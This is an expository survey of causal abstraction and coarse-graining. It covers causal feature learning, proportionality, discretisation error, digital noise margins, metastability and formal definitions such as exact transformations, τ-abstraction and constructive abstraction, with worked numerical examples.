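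They chose to look for four states of each variable, and two of the temperature states matched El Niño and La Niña. About 75% of the maps in one state met the usual threshold for El Niño, a temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in a reference region, and about 85% of those in another met the corresponding threshold for La Niña. The algorithm had no information about when past events occurred. El Niño appeared only when winds at the equator were unusually westerly, and in a quarter of those cases. K-means, a standard clustering method that groups similar maps rather than similar relations between wind and temperature, never identified the two events more precisely, even with 16 clusters.

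As a check, Chalupka and colleagues shuffled the dates so that the winds no longer matched the temperatures. All four wind states then predicted almost the same temperatures, as they should, and El Niño disappeared from the results. The temperature maps still fell into three or four groups, because the rule for grouping outputs separates those that differ in overall probability, even if the input has no effect on them.

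The study shows that the method can find a category that climate scientists already recognise. It is much weaker evidence that the wind states have determinate effects. Chalupka and colleagues say that the theorem guarantees this, but the theorem doesn't cover feedback, and they point out that ocean temperatures also affect the wind. Their grouping also compares only average temperatures, and two winds could lead to quite different temperature distributions with the same average. They suggest testing the hypothesis by setting the winds directly in climate models.

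Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, applied the method to a randomised trial of job training in the United States. They grouped participants by age, education and whether they had received the training, with the change in income as the outcome. Most participants under about 20 ended up in the same group whether or not they had received training, which suggests that it did little for them. Among older participants, the trained and untrained were easier to tell apart. A conventional regression also showed that older people gained significantly more from training. Because the trial randomised training but not age, this is good evidence that the effect of training depends on age, but not evidence about the effects of age itself.

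Their other main example was a trial in which 3,347 people received a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, a free subscription to the more conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. The original analysis found that both newspapers moved readers slightly in a liberal direction, though not significantly. When Huang and colleagues replaced the participants' background characteristics with the groups found by the algorithm, the estimated effect of the *Times* changed from liberal to conservative. This is more intuitive, but the estimates were about as uncertain as before, so the change of direction means little.

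### Where the method can go wrong

The theory covers only variables with finitely many values. Grouping the states of a gas by temperature gives uncountably many cells, and Chalupka had no version of the theorem for that case. Huang and colleagues handle continuous outcomes by dividing them into bins and comparing the probability of each bin. Two treatments can then count as equivalent even though one consistently gives better results within a bin, and the size of this error depends on how the bins are chosen.

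Learning the partition also requires assumptions that defining it doesn't. The algorithm estimates the effect of one micro-state from others like it, so it works best when responses change smoothly. But if a macrovariable has discrete values, responses jump at the boundaries between cells, and Chalupka expects mistakes there.

Estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the algorithm has to group states whose estimates are close. Unlike equality, closeness is not transitive. With a tolerance of .05, a response rate of .54 matches both .50 and .58, but these don't match each other. The number of cells can therefore depend on the tolerance and the clustering method. In the job-training study, Huang and colleagues chose the number of clusters themselves. They also prove that partitions exist that meet a weaker standard, in which the average effect across any sizeable part of a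 cell is close to the average across the whole cell. This standard still allows an individual state to have a very different effect from the rest of its cell.

The partition also depends on the chosen outcome. Chalupka notes that winds grouped by their effect on ocean temperature might need regrouping if the outcome were average income in the United States. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* argues that practical interests matter too, and that the method sometimes separates states we would do better to merge, or the reverse. For instance, a doctor has little reason to distinguish two diets with .300 and .301 risks of heart disease, although their effects are strictly different. But the doctor may well want to distinguish two diets with the same risk if one costs ten times as much. The paper proposes a variant that accounts for these interests. The original partition still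 seems the better starting point when people with different interests will use the same variable.

### Conditional irrelevance, proportionality and exclusion

A determinate effect is close to what Woodward, in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, calls conditional irrelevance. A few upper-level variables can replace many lower-level ones if, once interventions have fixed the upper-level values, further lower-level changes make no difference to the effect. The position of the horizontal bar is conditionally irrelevant to the pulse, because moving the bar changes many pixels but not the response. The pixels still matter *unconditionally*, since erasing the bar also means changing pixels. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, adds that this independence can be partial, so that only some lower-level details matter.

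Conditional irrelevance by itself doesn't favour coarse variables. A variable with a separate value for every possible image satisfies it trivially, because fixing that variable leaves no detail to change. Stephen Yablo's proportionality condition, proposed in 1992, also rules out unnecessary detail. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at something scarlet. Being scarlet is too specific to be the cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, and being coloured is too general. The causal partition of colours here has two cells, red and not red. A variable that records only whether the object is scarlet doesn't have a determinate effect, because "not scarlet" includes both crimson, which makes the pigeon peck, and blue, which doesn't.

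In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) holds that true causal claims can satisfy proportionality to different degrees. Replying to Hitchcock in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward connects proportionality with how fully a claim represents the range of dependency relations. The claim that the scarlet colour caused the pecking can therefore be true, even though it gives less information than it could about what else would have caused the pecking.

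Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's approach recommends explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty. The causal partition seems open to the second charge. If a cell is just the set of images that make a neuron fire, saying that the neuron fired because the image was in that cell is hardly informative. The classifier partly answers this charge, because it assigns new images to cells before anyone has seen their effects, and its predictions can be wrong. The description "contains a horizontal bar" is informative for the same reason. But if the only available description of a cell is a large neural network, we can predict the effect but have little explanation for it.

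The earlier objection, that the micro-state leaves a macrovariable with no effects of its own, is known as the causal exclusion argument, which Jaegwon Kim developed against mental causation. The presence of a bar is different from the exact state of the pixels, since many other states also contain a bar. An effect can have two separate sufficient causes, as when two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same moment, but this is not routine. So if the exact state of the pixels is sufficient for the neuron's response, the presence of a bar does not seem to cause it.

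The comparison with the gunmen is the weak point, because either gunman could have fired without the other, whereas C is a function of I, and do(C = c) just sets I to one of the states in cell c. C therefore has no effect beyond that of the pixels, but it adds information about which changes to the pixels would have made a difference.

A defender of the exclusion argument can reply that causing means physically producing an effect, and that only the pixels do that. The causal partition can't settle this disagreement about the word "cause", but anyone deciding what to change needs to know what makes a difference. This defence of coarse-grained variables also covers only those with determinate effects. Total cholesterol has no determinate effect on heart disease in the first cholesterol model, so HDL and LDL displace it as causes.

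## Cutting a continuous range into discrete states

Causal feature learning starts from a finite set of micro-states, but a voltage or a blood pressure can take any value in a range. Engineers and doctors divide such ranges into a few states, such as 0 and 1 or normal and high. Let r(x) be the probability of an effect when an experimenter sets the microvariable to x. If we divide the range into finitely many cells, every cell has a well-defined effect only if r is constant within each one.

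Suppose that x can take any value in an interval and that r is continuous. If r were constant on each of finitely many cells, it would take only finitely many values. But a continuous function that takes two different values on an interval also takes the infinitely many values in between. So no matter how many cells we use or where we put their boundaries, the division can be exact only if r is constant over the whole interval, in which case x makes no difference to the effect.

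A discrete variable that affects the response is therefore exact only if the response jumps or the permitted states have a gap. Otherwise, it is an approximation. The response jumps in the component that switches sharply at 0.6 volts. If an experimenter can set the wire only below 0.1 or above 0.9 volts, the permitted states have a gap, which is enough if the response is flat on each side of it.

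### The size of the error

Suppose someone reports a single probability for a whole cell, such as the average of r over it. For any realisation, the error is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of r in the cell. If the slope of r never exceeds L and the cell has width w, that difference is at most L × w.

Suppose the effect has probability r(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10x)) for x between −1 and 1, and we cut the range at 0. In the upper cell, r runs from .5 to nearly 1. An experimenter who picks values uniformly from the whole cell gets the effect with probability .93, but one whose equipment can only set x between 0 and .1 gets it with probability .62. Now suppose that nobody ever uses states with |x| below .5. In the rest of the upper cell, r runs from .9933 to .99995, a variation of less than .007. Without this gap, we would need at least 143 cells to keep the variation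 in each within .007, because r covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

The slope bound is often much larger than the actual variation. The steepest slope of r is 2.5, at x = 0, so the bound for the full upper cell is 2.5, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. With the gap, the bound is about .033, still five times the actual variation.

Ou and Nabi (2026), in *Coarsening Bias from Variable Discretization in Causal Functionals*, prove a similar bound for mediators, the variables through which a treatment acts. If researchers divide a mediator such as BMI into K equal bins, the error in the estimated effect shrinks at least as fast as 1/K, provided the outcome varies smoothly with the mediator. Most of the error comes from differences within bins. Suppose that people in the 25–30 bin have an average BMI of 27 with the treatment and 28 without it, and that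 blood pressure rises by 1 mmHg per point of BMI. Treating the two groups as alike causes an error of about 1 mmHg in that bin. Ou and Nabi remove this part of the error by evaluating the outcome at the average BMI within each bin, and the remaining error shrinks like 1/K².

Using more bins doesn't always make an estimate more accurate if the response jumps. *Lost in the Bins* (Liu, 2026) simulates a treatment whose true effect is 1. A background variable between 0 and 1 influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare, and the outcome also jumps by 3 when the variable passes .5. When the variable strongly influences who gets treated, adjusting for it with equal-width bins gives an estimate that is too high by about .15 with two bins, .21 with three and .04 with four. Three bins do worse than two because the jump falls inside the middle bin instead of on a boundary.

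### Forbidden voltages and signal restoration

Engineers design digital circuits with a gap between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1. Voltages below a lower threshold count as 0, those above an upper threshold count as 1, and those between them lie in a forbidden zone, where a device may produce any output or none. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) explains that a single threshold isn't practical because the closer a voltage is to it, the more precise and expensive the components needed to tell which side it is on. With two thresholds, a cheap, slightly inaccurate detector works well enough, because its switching point only has to lie somewhere in the forbidden zone.

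Noise can still push a signal into the forbidden zone on its way from one device to the next. To prevent this, engineers set stricter limits for outputs than for inputs. In one of the MIT examples, an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, follows these rules:

| | Counts as 0 | Counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | at most 0.5 V | at least 3.5 V |
| Input | at most 1 V | at least 3 V |

The half-volt differences between the output and input limits are the noise margins. Suppose one inverter sends a 0 at 0.4 volts and noise raises it to 0.9. The next inverter still accepts it as a 0 and outputs at least 3.5 volts, a clean 1. Each device removes the noise that the signal picked up before reaching it. If a chain of analogue copying devices added 0.01 volts at each step, the signal would be half a volt off after 50 steps. Nobody could detect the error from the signal alone, because every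 voltage would be a valid message.

Restoring a signal requires a device whose output changes faster than its input over part of the range. As the inverter's input rises from 1 to 3 volts, its output has to fall by at least 3 volts, so somewhere in the forbidden zone the output must change at least 1.5 times as fast as the input. Outside that zone the response has to be flatter, because the output can't go beyond the supply voltage. Resistors, capacitors and inductors alone can't produce such a response, so digital circuits need nonlinear devices such as transistors.

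The output voltage still varies a little with the input voltage, even within the permitted bands, but all the variation stays within one output band. The input bit therefore has a determinate effect on the output bit, though not on the exact output voltage. This holds through any number of devices, as long as the noise stays within the margins. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* accordingly includes a transistor circuit among its ten systems with agreed high-level explanations.

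The gap also reduces what a wire can carry, from many distinguishable voltages to one bit. Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, compare a dimmer switch with the same switch restricted to its two end positions. They score each switch by how much information its setting gives, on average, about the light's brightness if all available settings are equally likely. The dimmer scores higher than the two-position switch when errors in setting the switch and measuring the light are small, but lower when they are large. Its score falls because the average includes intermediate positions that large errors make almost useless. Removing those positions doesn't give anyone more control, because the owner of a dimmer can always choose to use only its ends.

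### Attractors

A system can also form discrete states without anyone restricting where it starts, if its dynamics carry many starting points to the same place. A simple example is

dx/dt = x − x³,

where x is the system's position and dx/dt is its rate of change. The system stays still at −1, 0 and 1. From any other positive position it moves towards 1, and from any other negative position towards −1. The points 1 and −1 are attractors, and the starting points that lead to each form its basin of attraction. The final state therefore jumps as the starting point passes 0, although the equation itself is smooth. Neuroscientists have looked for attractors like these in brain activity.

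The system approaches the same final state from .01 as from .5, but more slowly. The time needed to get from a to b, both between 0 and 1, is F(b) − F(a), where F(x) = ½ ln(x²/(1 − x²)). Reaching .9 takes about 5.3 time units from .01 and 1.3 from .5. After 2 time units, a system that started at .5 has reached .97, while one that started at .01 has reached only .07. Starting in the positive basin thus has a determinate effect on which state the system ends up in, but not on when it gets there. Each tenfold reduction in the starting distance from 0 adds about 2.3 time units, so no fixed amount of time is enough for the system to reach .9 from every starting point in the basin.

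### Metastability and Buridan's principle

The final state can jump as the starting point varies because the system only approaches that state over time. At any fixed time, the position is still a continuous function of the starting point, so some starting points leave the system between the two attractors. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, generalises this to the principle that no mechanism can always make a discrete decision about a continuous input within a fixed time. The name comes from the donkey that starves midway between two bales of hay. Suppose the bales are at 0 and 1, a donkey that starts at a bale stays there, and the donkey's position at time t depends continuously on where it started. Then some starting points must leave it between the bales at time t, even if t is long enough for it to starve.

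This problem occurs in computers whenever a signal arrives from outside at an arbitrary moment. A flip-flop, the circuit that stores a bit, contains a loop that is stable at two voltages and can also balance at a third, unstable voltage in the forbidden zone, a state engineers call metastable. If the input changes just as a clock pulse makes the flip-flop store it, the loop may start near the metastable voltage. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) explain that either value would be acceptable in this case, but that no circuit, even with perfect components, can be guaranteed to settle on one by a given deadline. Until the flip-flop settles, some connected devices may treat the intermediate voltage as a 0 and others as a 1.

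A draft textbook chapter, *Metastability*, illustrates the delay with a simulated ball released 10⁻¹³ metres from the top of a hill. The ball appears to stay still for about 10 seconds before rolling down. Changing the shape of the hill wouldn't eliminate such delays. The chapter cites a proof by Marino that, under mild assumptions, any system with two stable states has inputs that leave it between them for arbitrarily long.

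Several apparent solutions only move the problem. A tutorial from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a judge who must answer yes or no by a deadline. Flipping a coin doesn't guarantee an answer, because the coin may balance on its edge. Nor does a rule of answering "yes" if a clerk hasn't replied within 55 seconds, because the judge may be unable to decide whether the reply came in time. Random noise makes it practically impossible to hold a system at the balance point on purpose, but Lamport points out that noise is as likely to push a system towards that point as away from it. *Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4, The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem* likewise reports that noise doesn't change a circuit's average response near the balance point.

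Waiting, however, works very well in practice. In the latch model in *Metastability*, with a delay of 2 picoseconds per inverter and a gain of 3, each extra 3.3 picoseconds or so of waiting narrows the range of dangerous arrival times by a factor of ten. The MIT notes recommend passing the signal through a second flip-flop, which gives the first one a full clock cycle to settle. A system that might otherwise fail every few hours then runs for years or decades between failures. Inside the computer, the problem normally doesn't arise, because the clock keeps devices from reading a bit while it is changing.

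The principle assumes that physical systems respond continuously, which no experiment of finite precision can prove. Quantum measurements seem to be an exception, because measuring an electron's spin gives either up or down. Lamport replies that a real apparatus spreads electrons over a continuous range of positions, with some landing between the two peaks, but he admits he has no general argument. The assumption seems safe for ordinary circuits, and it implies that no device can turn a continuous range of inputs into perfectly separated states by a fixed deadline. A device can produce discrete states only if its inputs are already separate, it has unlimited time, or a small risk of failure is acceptable.

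### Dichotomised exposures

Epidemiologists often divide a continuous exposure in two, with no gap between the two ranges, and estimate the effect of being above the cut-off. A systolic blood pressure of 139 mmHg, for example, counts as normal under a cut-off of 140, though its risk is probably almost the same as at 140. *The Impact Of Coarsening The Explanatory Variable Of Interest* (Stitelman, Hubbard and Jewell, 2010) gives two assumptions, either of which is enough for an unbiased estimate. Effect equivalence requires all exposure levels on the same side of the cut-off to have the same effect. Mechanism equivalence requires the intervention to produce the exposure levels on each side in the same proportions as in the data.

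Lee, Hubbard and Schuler (2024) show in *Bridging Binarization* that when the effects differ and there is no unmeasured confounding, the estimate compares two imaginary policies, one that puts everyone above the cut and one that puts everyone below it. Each policy keeps the exposures it allows in their existing proportions among people with the same background characteristics. Suppose a quarter of people have exposure 1, a quarter have exposure 2 and half have exposure 3. Under a policy that bans exposure 1, a third would have exposure 2 and two-thirds exposure 3. If exposure 2 carries a risk of .1 and exposure 3 a risk of .4, the average risk would be .3. If everyone with exposure 1 moved to exposure 2 instead, the average would be .25.

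Lee and colleagues argue that specifying the policies answers the objection about multiple versions of treatment. But as with the surgeons, the estimate then holds only for the existing mix of versions. A drug that lowers patients' blood pressure from 160 to 138 doesn't give them the same mix of pressures as people who were below 140 all along.

The usual estimate also compares two extremes, neither of which resembles the present. A hospital that plans to bring all its patients below 140 wants to know how their risk would change from its current level, not from a world in which everyone is above 140. Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with Californian births and a law that requires a buffer of about a kilometre between homes and oil or gas wells. Moving everyone from within a kilometre of a well to beyond it raises the estimated probability of low birth weight by 0.205 percentage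 points, but the increase compared with the actual situation is only 0.008 points. One would expect decreases if wells are harmful, though both estimates are less than two standard deviations from zero. The law probably wouldn't preserve the existing proportions either, because closing the nearest well may leave a household much farther from the next one.

Dichotomising causes a further problem in Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments. Burgess and Labrecque (2018), in *Mendelian randomization with a binary exposure variable*, point out that a variant can raise someone's blood pressure, and with it their risk of disease, without making them hypertensive. The variant then affects disease by a route other than hypertension, so it isn't a valid instrument for hypertension unless risk changes only at the cut-off. Suppose that a variant raises everyone's blood pressure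 enough to add 0.2 percentage points to their risk of heart disease. If this makes 4% of the population hypertensive, the standard estimate of hypertension's effect is 0.2 points divided by 0.04, or 5 points. In a population with fewer people near the cut-off, where the same variant makes only 1% hypertensive, the estimate is 20 points, although blood pressure affects the heart in the same way. Burgess and Labrecque conclude that such studies can still test whether blood pressure has *any* effect, but that researchers should interpret them as studies of blood pressure rather than hypertension.

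## Consistency between whole causal models

The conditions so far concern one macrovariable and one effect. Most scientific models have more variables, and a variable is often the effect of one and the cause of another. Researchers may also set several variables together, or set one and then another. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore compare two whole causal models of the same system, one detailed and one coarse, and ask whether both give the same result for every permitted intervention.

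### Exact transformations

Two maps connect the models. One is the coarse-graining map τ. The other, ω, gives a macro-intervention for every permitted micro-intervention. In a model of an election, for example, ω might send "make voters 1 to 33 all vote yes" to "set the first group's total to 33". Let X stand for all the microvariables together and Y for all the macrovariables. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every permitted micro-intervention i,

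P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i))),

and if ω also meets two requirements, surjectivity and order preservation.

We can intervene on the microvariables and then coarse-grain the result, or coarse-grain first and then perform the matching macro-intervention. The equation requires both routes to end at the same probability distribution. They can be drawn as two paths around a square, from the undisturbed micro-model in the top left corner to that distribution in the bottom right, where moving right means intervening and moving down means coarse-graining. Rubenstein and colleagues attach a second square on the right for a further intervention on top of the first, and the routes must agree there too.

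Surjectivity means that every intervention in the coarse model matches at least one in the detailed model. Without it, the coarse model could include interventions that nobody can perform, and nothing would constrain its predictions about them.

Order preservation concerns interventions that build on each other. One intervention comes before another if the second makes all the same settings as the first, and possibly more. For example, setting X₂ to 0 comes before setting both X₁ and X₂ to 0, and doing nothing comes before every other intervention. Order preservation requires that if i comes before j, then ω(i) comes before ω(j) or is the same intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues don't require the reverse, because then no two micro-interventions could map to the same macro-intervention.

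### What the order of interventions prevents

To show why the order matters, Rubenstein and colleagues construct a micro-system with three variables. A coin flip sets X₁ to 1 or −1, X₂ = −X₁, and X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + noise. The macrovariables are Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₃. Y₁ is always 0 if nobody intervenes, but if an experimenter sets X₂ to 0, Y₁ becomes 1 or −1 depending on the coin.

Now take a macro-model in which an undisturbed Y₁ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y₂ = Y₁ + noise. We can match the untouched micro-system to do(Y₁ = 0), and the micro-intervention do(X₂ = 0) to doing nothing. Every pair of distributions then agrees, but anyone using the macro-model would conclude that somebody had intervened on the untouched micro-system. Order preservation rules out this matching, because doing nothing comes before do(X₂ = 0), but do(Y₁ = 0) doesn't come before doing nothing.

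Consistency requires more than matching "no intervention" in the micro-model to "no intervention" in the macro-model. In a second example, X₁ is always 1 and X₂ is random. The intervention do(X₂ = 0) matches do(Y₁ = 1), and setting both X₁ and X₂ to 0 matches do(Y₁ = 0). An experimenter who has set X₂ to 0 can then set X₁ to 0, but in the macro-model this second step contradicts the first, because Y₁ can't be both 1 and 0.

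Some coarse-grainings have no exact macro-model. In the coin-flip system, do(X₂ = 0) leaves both macrovariables varying, so it can't match an intervention that fixes one of them. It can't match the macro-model without an intervention either, because that must match the untouched system, which behaves differently. Total cholesterol is another inexact case, because diets that produce the same total can have different effects.

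Leaving out a variable, by contrast, is often an exact transformation. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a model can drop any variable that affects nothing else, such as the indicator lamp in the wire example. If the model has no causal loops, it can also drop any variable that no permitted intervention sets, such as the driver. Dropping the driver leaves the wire and the lamp with correlated noise, because the driver affected both. Chaining exact transformations gives another exact transformation, so a biologist could go from molecules to cells and then from cells to organs. A further theorem covers systems that settle into equilibrium.

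### Averaging many causes and effects

Suppose n variables W linearly affect m variables Z, so that Zᵢ = Σⱼ AᵢⱼWⱼ + noise, and the macrovariables are the mean of the Ws and the mean of the Zs. Experimenters may set all the Ws, all the Zs, both or neither. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the coarse model is exact if every column of A has the same sum, so that one extra unit of any W has the same total effect on the Zs.

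Two small systems, without noise, show why this matters:

| Equations | Column sums | W set to | Mean of W | Z | Mean of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ = W₁, Z₂ = 2W₁ + 3W₂ | 3 and 3 | (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 4) | 3 |
| Z₁ = W₁, Z₂ = 2W₁ + 3W₂ | 3 and 3 | (0, 2) | 1 | (0, 6) | 3 |
| Z₁ = W₁, Z₂ = 2W₁ + W₂ | 3 and 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 4) | 3 |
| Z₁ = W₁, Z₂ = 2W₁ + W₂ | 3 and 1 | (0, 2) | 1 | (0, 2) | 1 |

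In the first system, setting the mean of W to 1 always gives Z a mean of 3, however W's mean is set. In the second, the mean of Z may be 3 or 1, depending on how the experimenter sets the mean of W. If two columns have different sums, moving a unit from one cause to the other changes the mean of Z without changing the mean of W, so equal column sums are necessary as well as sufficient. This is the same requirement as Tsao and colleagues' first condition for aggregated treatments, that every component have the same effect per unit.

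To find the coefficient in the coarse model, let a be the common column sum and leave out the noise. Then

mean of Z = (1/m) Σᵢ Σⱼ AᵢⱼWⱼ = (a/m) Σⱼ Wⱼ = (an/m) × mean of W,

because the Ws add up to n times their mean. In the first system, this gives 3 × 2/2 = 3, which agrees with the table. Rubenstein and colleagues print a/m in both the theorem and its proof, which would predict a mean of 1.5 for Z. They seem to have replaced the sum of the Ws with their mean. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the correct an/m. The slip affects only the coefficient, and the coarse model is still exact once we correct it.

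This result can fail when a variable is added to the model. In the first system, Z₁ is 2 when W is (2, 0) and 0 when W is (0, 2), although the mean of Z is the same in both cases. If a variable V depends only on Z₁, then setting the mean of W to 1 has a determinate effect on the mean of Z but not on V. Adding V to the exact model of the two means therefore makes it inexact.

### Adding a permitted intervention

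Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their coarse models depend on limited sets of interventions, which matters here in two ways. First, a new intervention can give a macro-variable the same value as an old one did but have a different effect. Suppose that W₁ and W₂ in the second system are always equal because one source drives both, and that experimenters can only set them to equal values. Setting both to w gives Z = (w, 3w), so the mean of Z is always twice the mean of W, and the coarse model is exact despite the unequal columns. If new equipment then allows experimenters to set W to (2, 0), the coarse model predicts a mean of 2 for Z, but the actual mean is 3.

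Second, a new intervention may not correspond to any intervention in the coarse model. Suppose that an experimenter can set W₁ to 2 in the first system and let W₂ continue to vary at random. The mean of W then varies too, so the experimenter has neither set it to a value nor left it alone. The mean of Z is still three times the mean of W, so the coarse equation remains correct, but ω can't map the new intervention to any coarse one.

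### From τ-abstraction to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. For example, one model might describe a lamp that happens to be always on, and another a kettle that happens to be always boiling. The only permitted intervention in each is to do nothing. If τ sends every state of the lamp to "boiling", the kettle model is an exact transformation of the lamp model. A similar map works in the other direction.

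They define a stricter relation, τ-abstraction, with three requirements. First, τ must map at least one detailed state to each macro-state, so it can't send everything to "boiling", and the coarse model can't have states that correspond to nothing in the detailed one.

The second is that the models must agree for every setting of the noise, not just for one probability distribution. The earlier component, which outputs a 1 on heads when the voltage is 0.6 and on tails when it is 0.9, fails this test because no single macro-model can give the right output for every flip.

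The third is that τ must determine ω. Suppose that X₂ copies X₁ in one model, while the two variables are unconnected in another. Experimenters are allowed to set X₁ in the first model and to set both variables to the same value in the second. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω matches "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", then each model is an exact transformation of the other, although X₁ affects X₂ in only one of them.

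To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ. They apply τ to all the micro-states compatible with an intervention. If the result is exactly the set of macro-states in which certain macrovariables have certain values, ω maps the intervention to setting those macrovariables to those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no macro-counterpart. In their election model, 99 people vote on a proposition, and the macrovariables include the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33. Making one person vote yes has no counterpart, because that group's total can still be anywhere from 1 to 33. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total.

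A τ-abstraction can still permit only a few interventions, and the fewer it permits, the less there is to check. Strong abstraction prevents this by requiring that every possible macro-intervention have a micro-counterpart and that the models agree on every micro-intervention to which the rule assigns a match.

Sensible coarse models can fail either part. For example, one macrovariable might count the black pixels in the upper half of a 100 × 100 grid, and another those in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so setting the upper count to 5,000 forces the left count to at least 2,500 rather than leaving it free to be 0. Some macro-interventions therefore have no counterpart among interventions on the pixels. These variables also fail Woodward's independent fixability test.

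The other failure occurs when the microvariables are an object's speed, height and mass, and the macrovariables are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass to 2 kilograms leaves every combination of energies possible, since the speed and height could still be anything. The rule therefore matches this intervention with doing nothing, even though doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern recover a τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that set speed, height and mass together.

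They seem to have overlooked that their rule causes the same problem for averages. Setting W₁ to 2 leaves the mean of W free to take any value, so the rule matches this intervention with doing nothing. Taken literally, their definition of strong abstraction excludes the averaging model, though they count it as one.

Constructive abstraction, the last step, also requires τ to work cluster by cluster, as Xia and Bareinboim's maps do. No microvariable belongs to two clusters, and each macrovariable's value depends only on its own cluster. The election model becomes constructive once it includes interventions on whole groups. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, and it is also the easiest to specify. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which applies these definitions, points out that choosing a function for each cluster determines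 τ completely.

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. One of their examples suggests why. Let Y₁ be 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and let Y₂ be 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1, so that both macrovariables depend on X₃. Setting X₃ to 0 leaves all four macro-states possible, so the rule matches this intervention with doing nothing. But the intervention generally makes Y₁ and Y₂ less likely to be 1, so the abstraction isn't strong.

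All these definitions require perfect agreement, which *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) relaxes.

### The categorical unification

Category theory, the mathematics of how processes fit together, gives a more compact way to state these conditions. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) draw one square for each macrovariable. In each square, coarse-graining the causes and then running the macro-mechanism must give the same distribution as running the micro-mechanisms and then coarse-graining their output. If every square meets this condition, the coarse-graining maps form a natural transformation. In practice, the squares can be checked one mechanism at a time, so ten macrovariables require only ten checks, even though there are 1,024 combinations of variables on which somebody might intervene.

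Lorenz and Tull's *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that this definition needs a technical correction, and that even the corrected version misses some constructive abstractions. Suppose a battery with a fixed charge powers two lamps, and the macro-model contains only the lamps. The macro-model correctly predicts the result of every intervention on them. But translating it mechanism by mechanism would require including the battery in both lamps' mechanisms, and the result would not match the original system, which has one battery. Passing the check for each mechanism is therefore sufficient for a constructive abstraction, but not necessary. Lorenz and Tull leave open how many abstractions of practical interest pass it.

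Englberger and Dhami don't settle whether exact transformations fit their scheme. Lorenz and Tull include them by requiring the models to agree only on a chosen set of queries, such as the effect of setting G₁. A constructive abstraction translates each type of macro-intervention into a type of micro-intervention, so setting a group's total becomes setting that group's votes. An exact transformation instead maps particular micro-interventions to particular macro-interventions, and it can map many to one. In both cases, the two routes must agree. Under this definition, constructive abstraction covers only interventions on whole clusters, so setting W₁ alone is no longer a problem for averages.

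Lorenz and Tull also suggest replacing order preservation with the simpler condition that combining two micro-interventions should match combining their macro-counterparts. This condition implies order preservation and seems closer to what an experimenter wants to know.

Englberger and Dhami distinguish two ways to justify grouping the states of a variable B in a chain A → B → C. The states may have the same effect on C, which is the condition behind the causal partition, or A may always produce them in the same proportions. As an example of the second, suppose two states of B give C with probabilities .1 and .8, and every setting of A that leads to either state produces the two equally often. C then has probability .45 under any of those settings. The coarse model correctly predicts the effect of setting A, so it is useful for choosing among A's settings. It is not useful for deciding how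 to set B, because setting B directly gives C a probability of .1 or .8, depending on the state. Englberger and Dhami call this second kind of abstraction effect-focused, because it groups the states of an effect by how its causes produce them.

Their framework also covers interventions that don't line up with whole variables. Suppose a researcher cares about the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂ of two microvariables. Raising s by 2 without changing d requires raising both x₁ and x₂ by 1. Each pair of values for s and d corresponds to exactly one pair for x₁ and x₂, so the researcher can describe the system using s and d as separate variables. This doesn't work for three quantities, such as x₁, x₂ and s, because any two determine the third. Englberger and Dhami relate this case to neural networks, which may represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

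They present such examples as strong abstractions that aren't constructive, which would refute Beckers and Halpern's conjecture. Under the original rule, however, the example with s and d isn't strong, because setting x₁, x₂ or both never fixes s while leaving d free. It becomes strong only if experimenters can also set combinations of microvariables directly. Lorenz and Tull likewise note that the conjecture relies on restricting micro-interventions to setting individual variables, and they regard it as open.

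## Which actions count as setting a macrovariable

An exact transformation includes a map from micro-interventions to macro-interventions. Someone has to choose that map by deciding which physical actions count as setting a macrovariable. If the realisations of a macro-value have different effects, this choice can give the macro-value a well-defined effect. We can permit only actions that have the same effect, as circuit designers do when they forbid voltages near the threshold. Or we can permit all of them, fix how often each occurs and report the average effect.

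### Actions that settle the direction of causation

*Phenomenological Causality* gives an example in which the permitted actions determine which macrovariable is the cause, not just the size of the effect. X₁ causes Y₁, with Y₁ = X₁, and Y₂ causes X₂, with X₂ = Y₂. The macrovariables are the mean of the two Xs and the mean of the two Ys.

An experimenter can raise the mean of the Xs by 1 by adding 2 to either X₁ or X₂. Adding 2 to X₁ also adds 2 to Y₁, which raises the mean of the Ys by 1. Adding 2 to X₂ does nothing to the Ys, because X₂ is only an effect. What experimenters conclude therefore depends on which variables they can reach:

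| Variables they can set | Does changing the mean of the Xs change the mean of the Ys? | Does changing the mean of the Ys change the mean of the Xs? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and Y₁ | yes | no | the Xs cause the Ys |
| X₂ and Y₂ | no | yes | the Ys cause the Xs |
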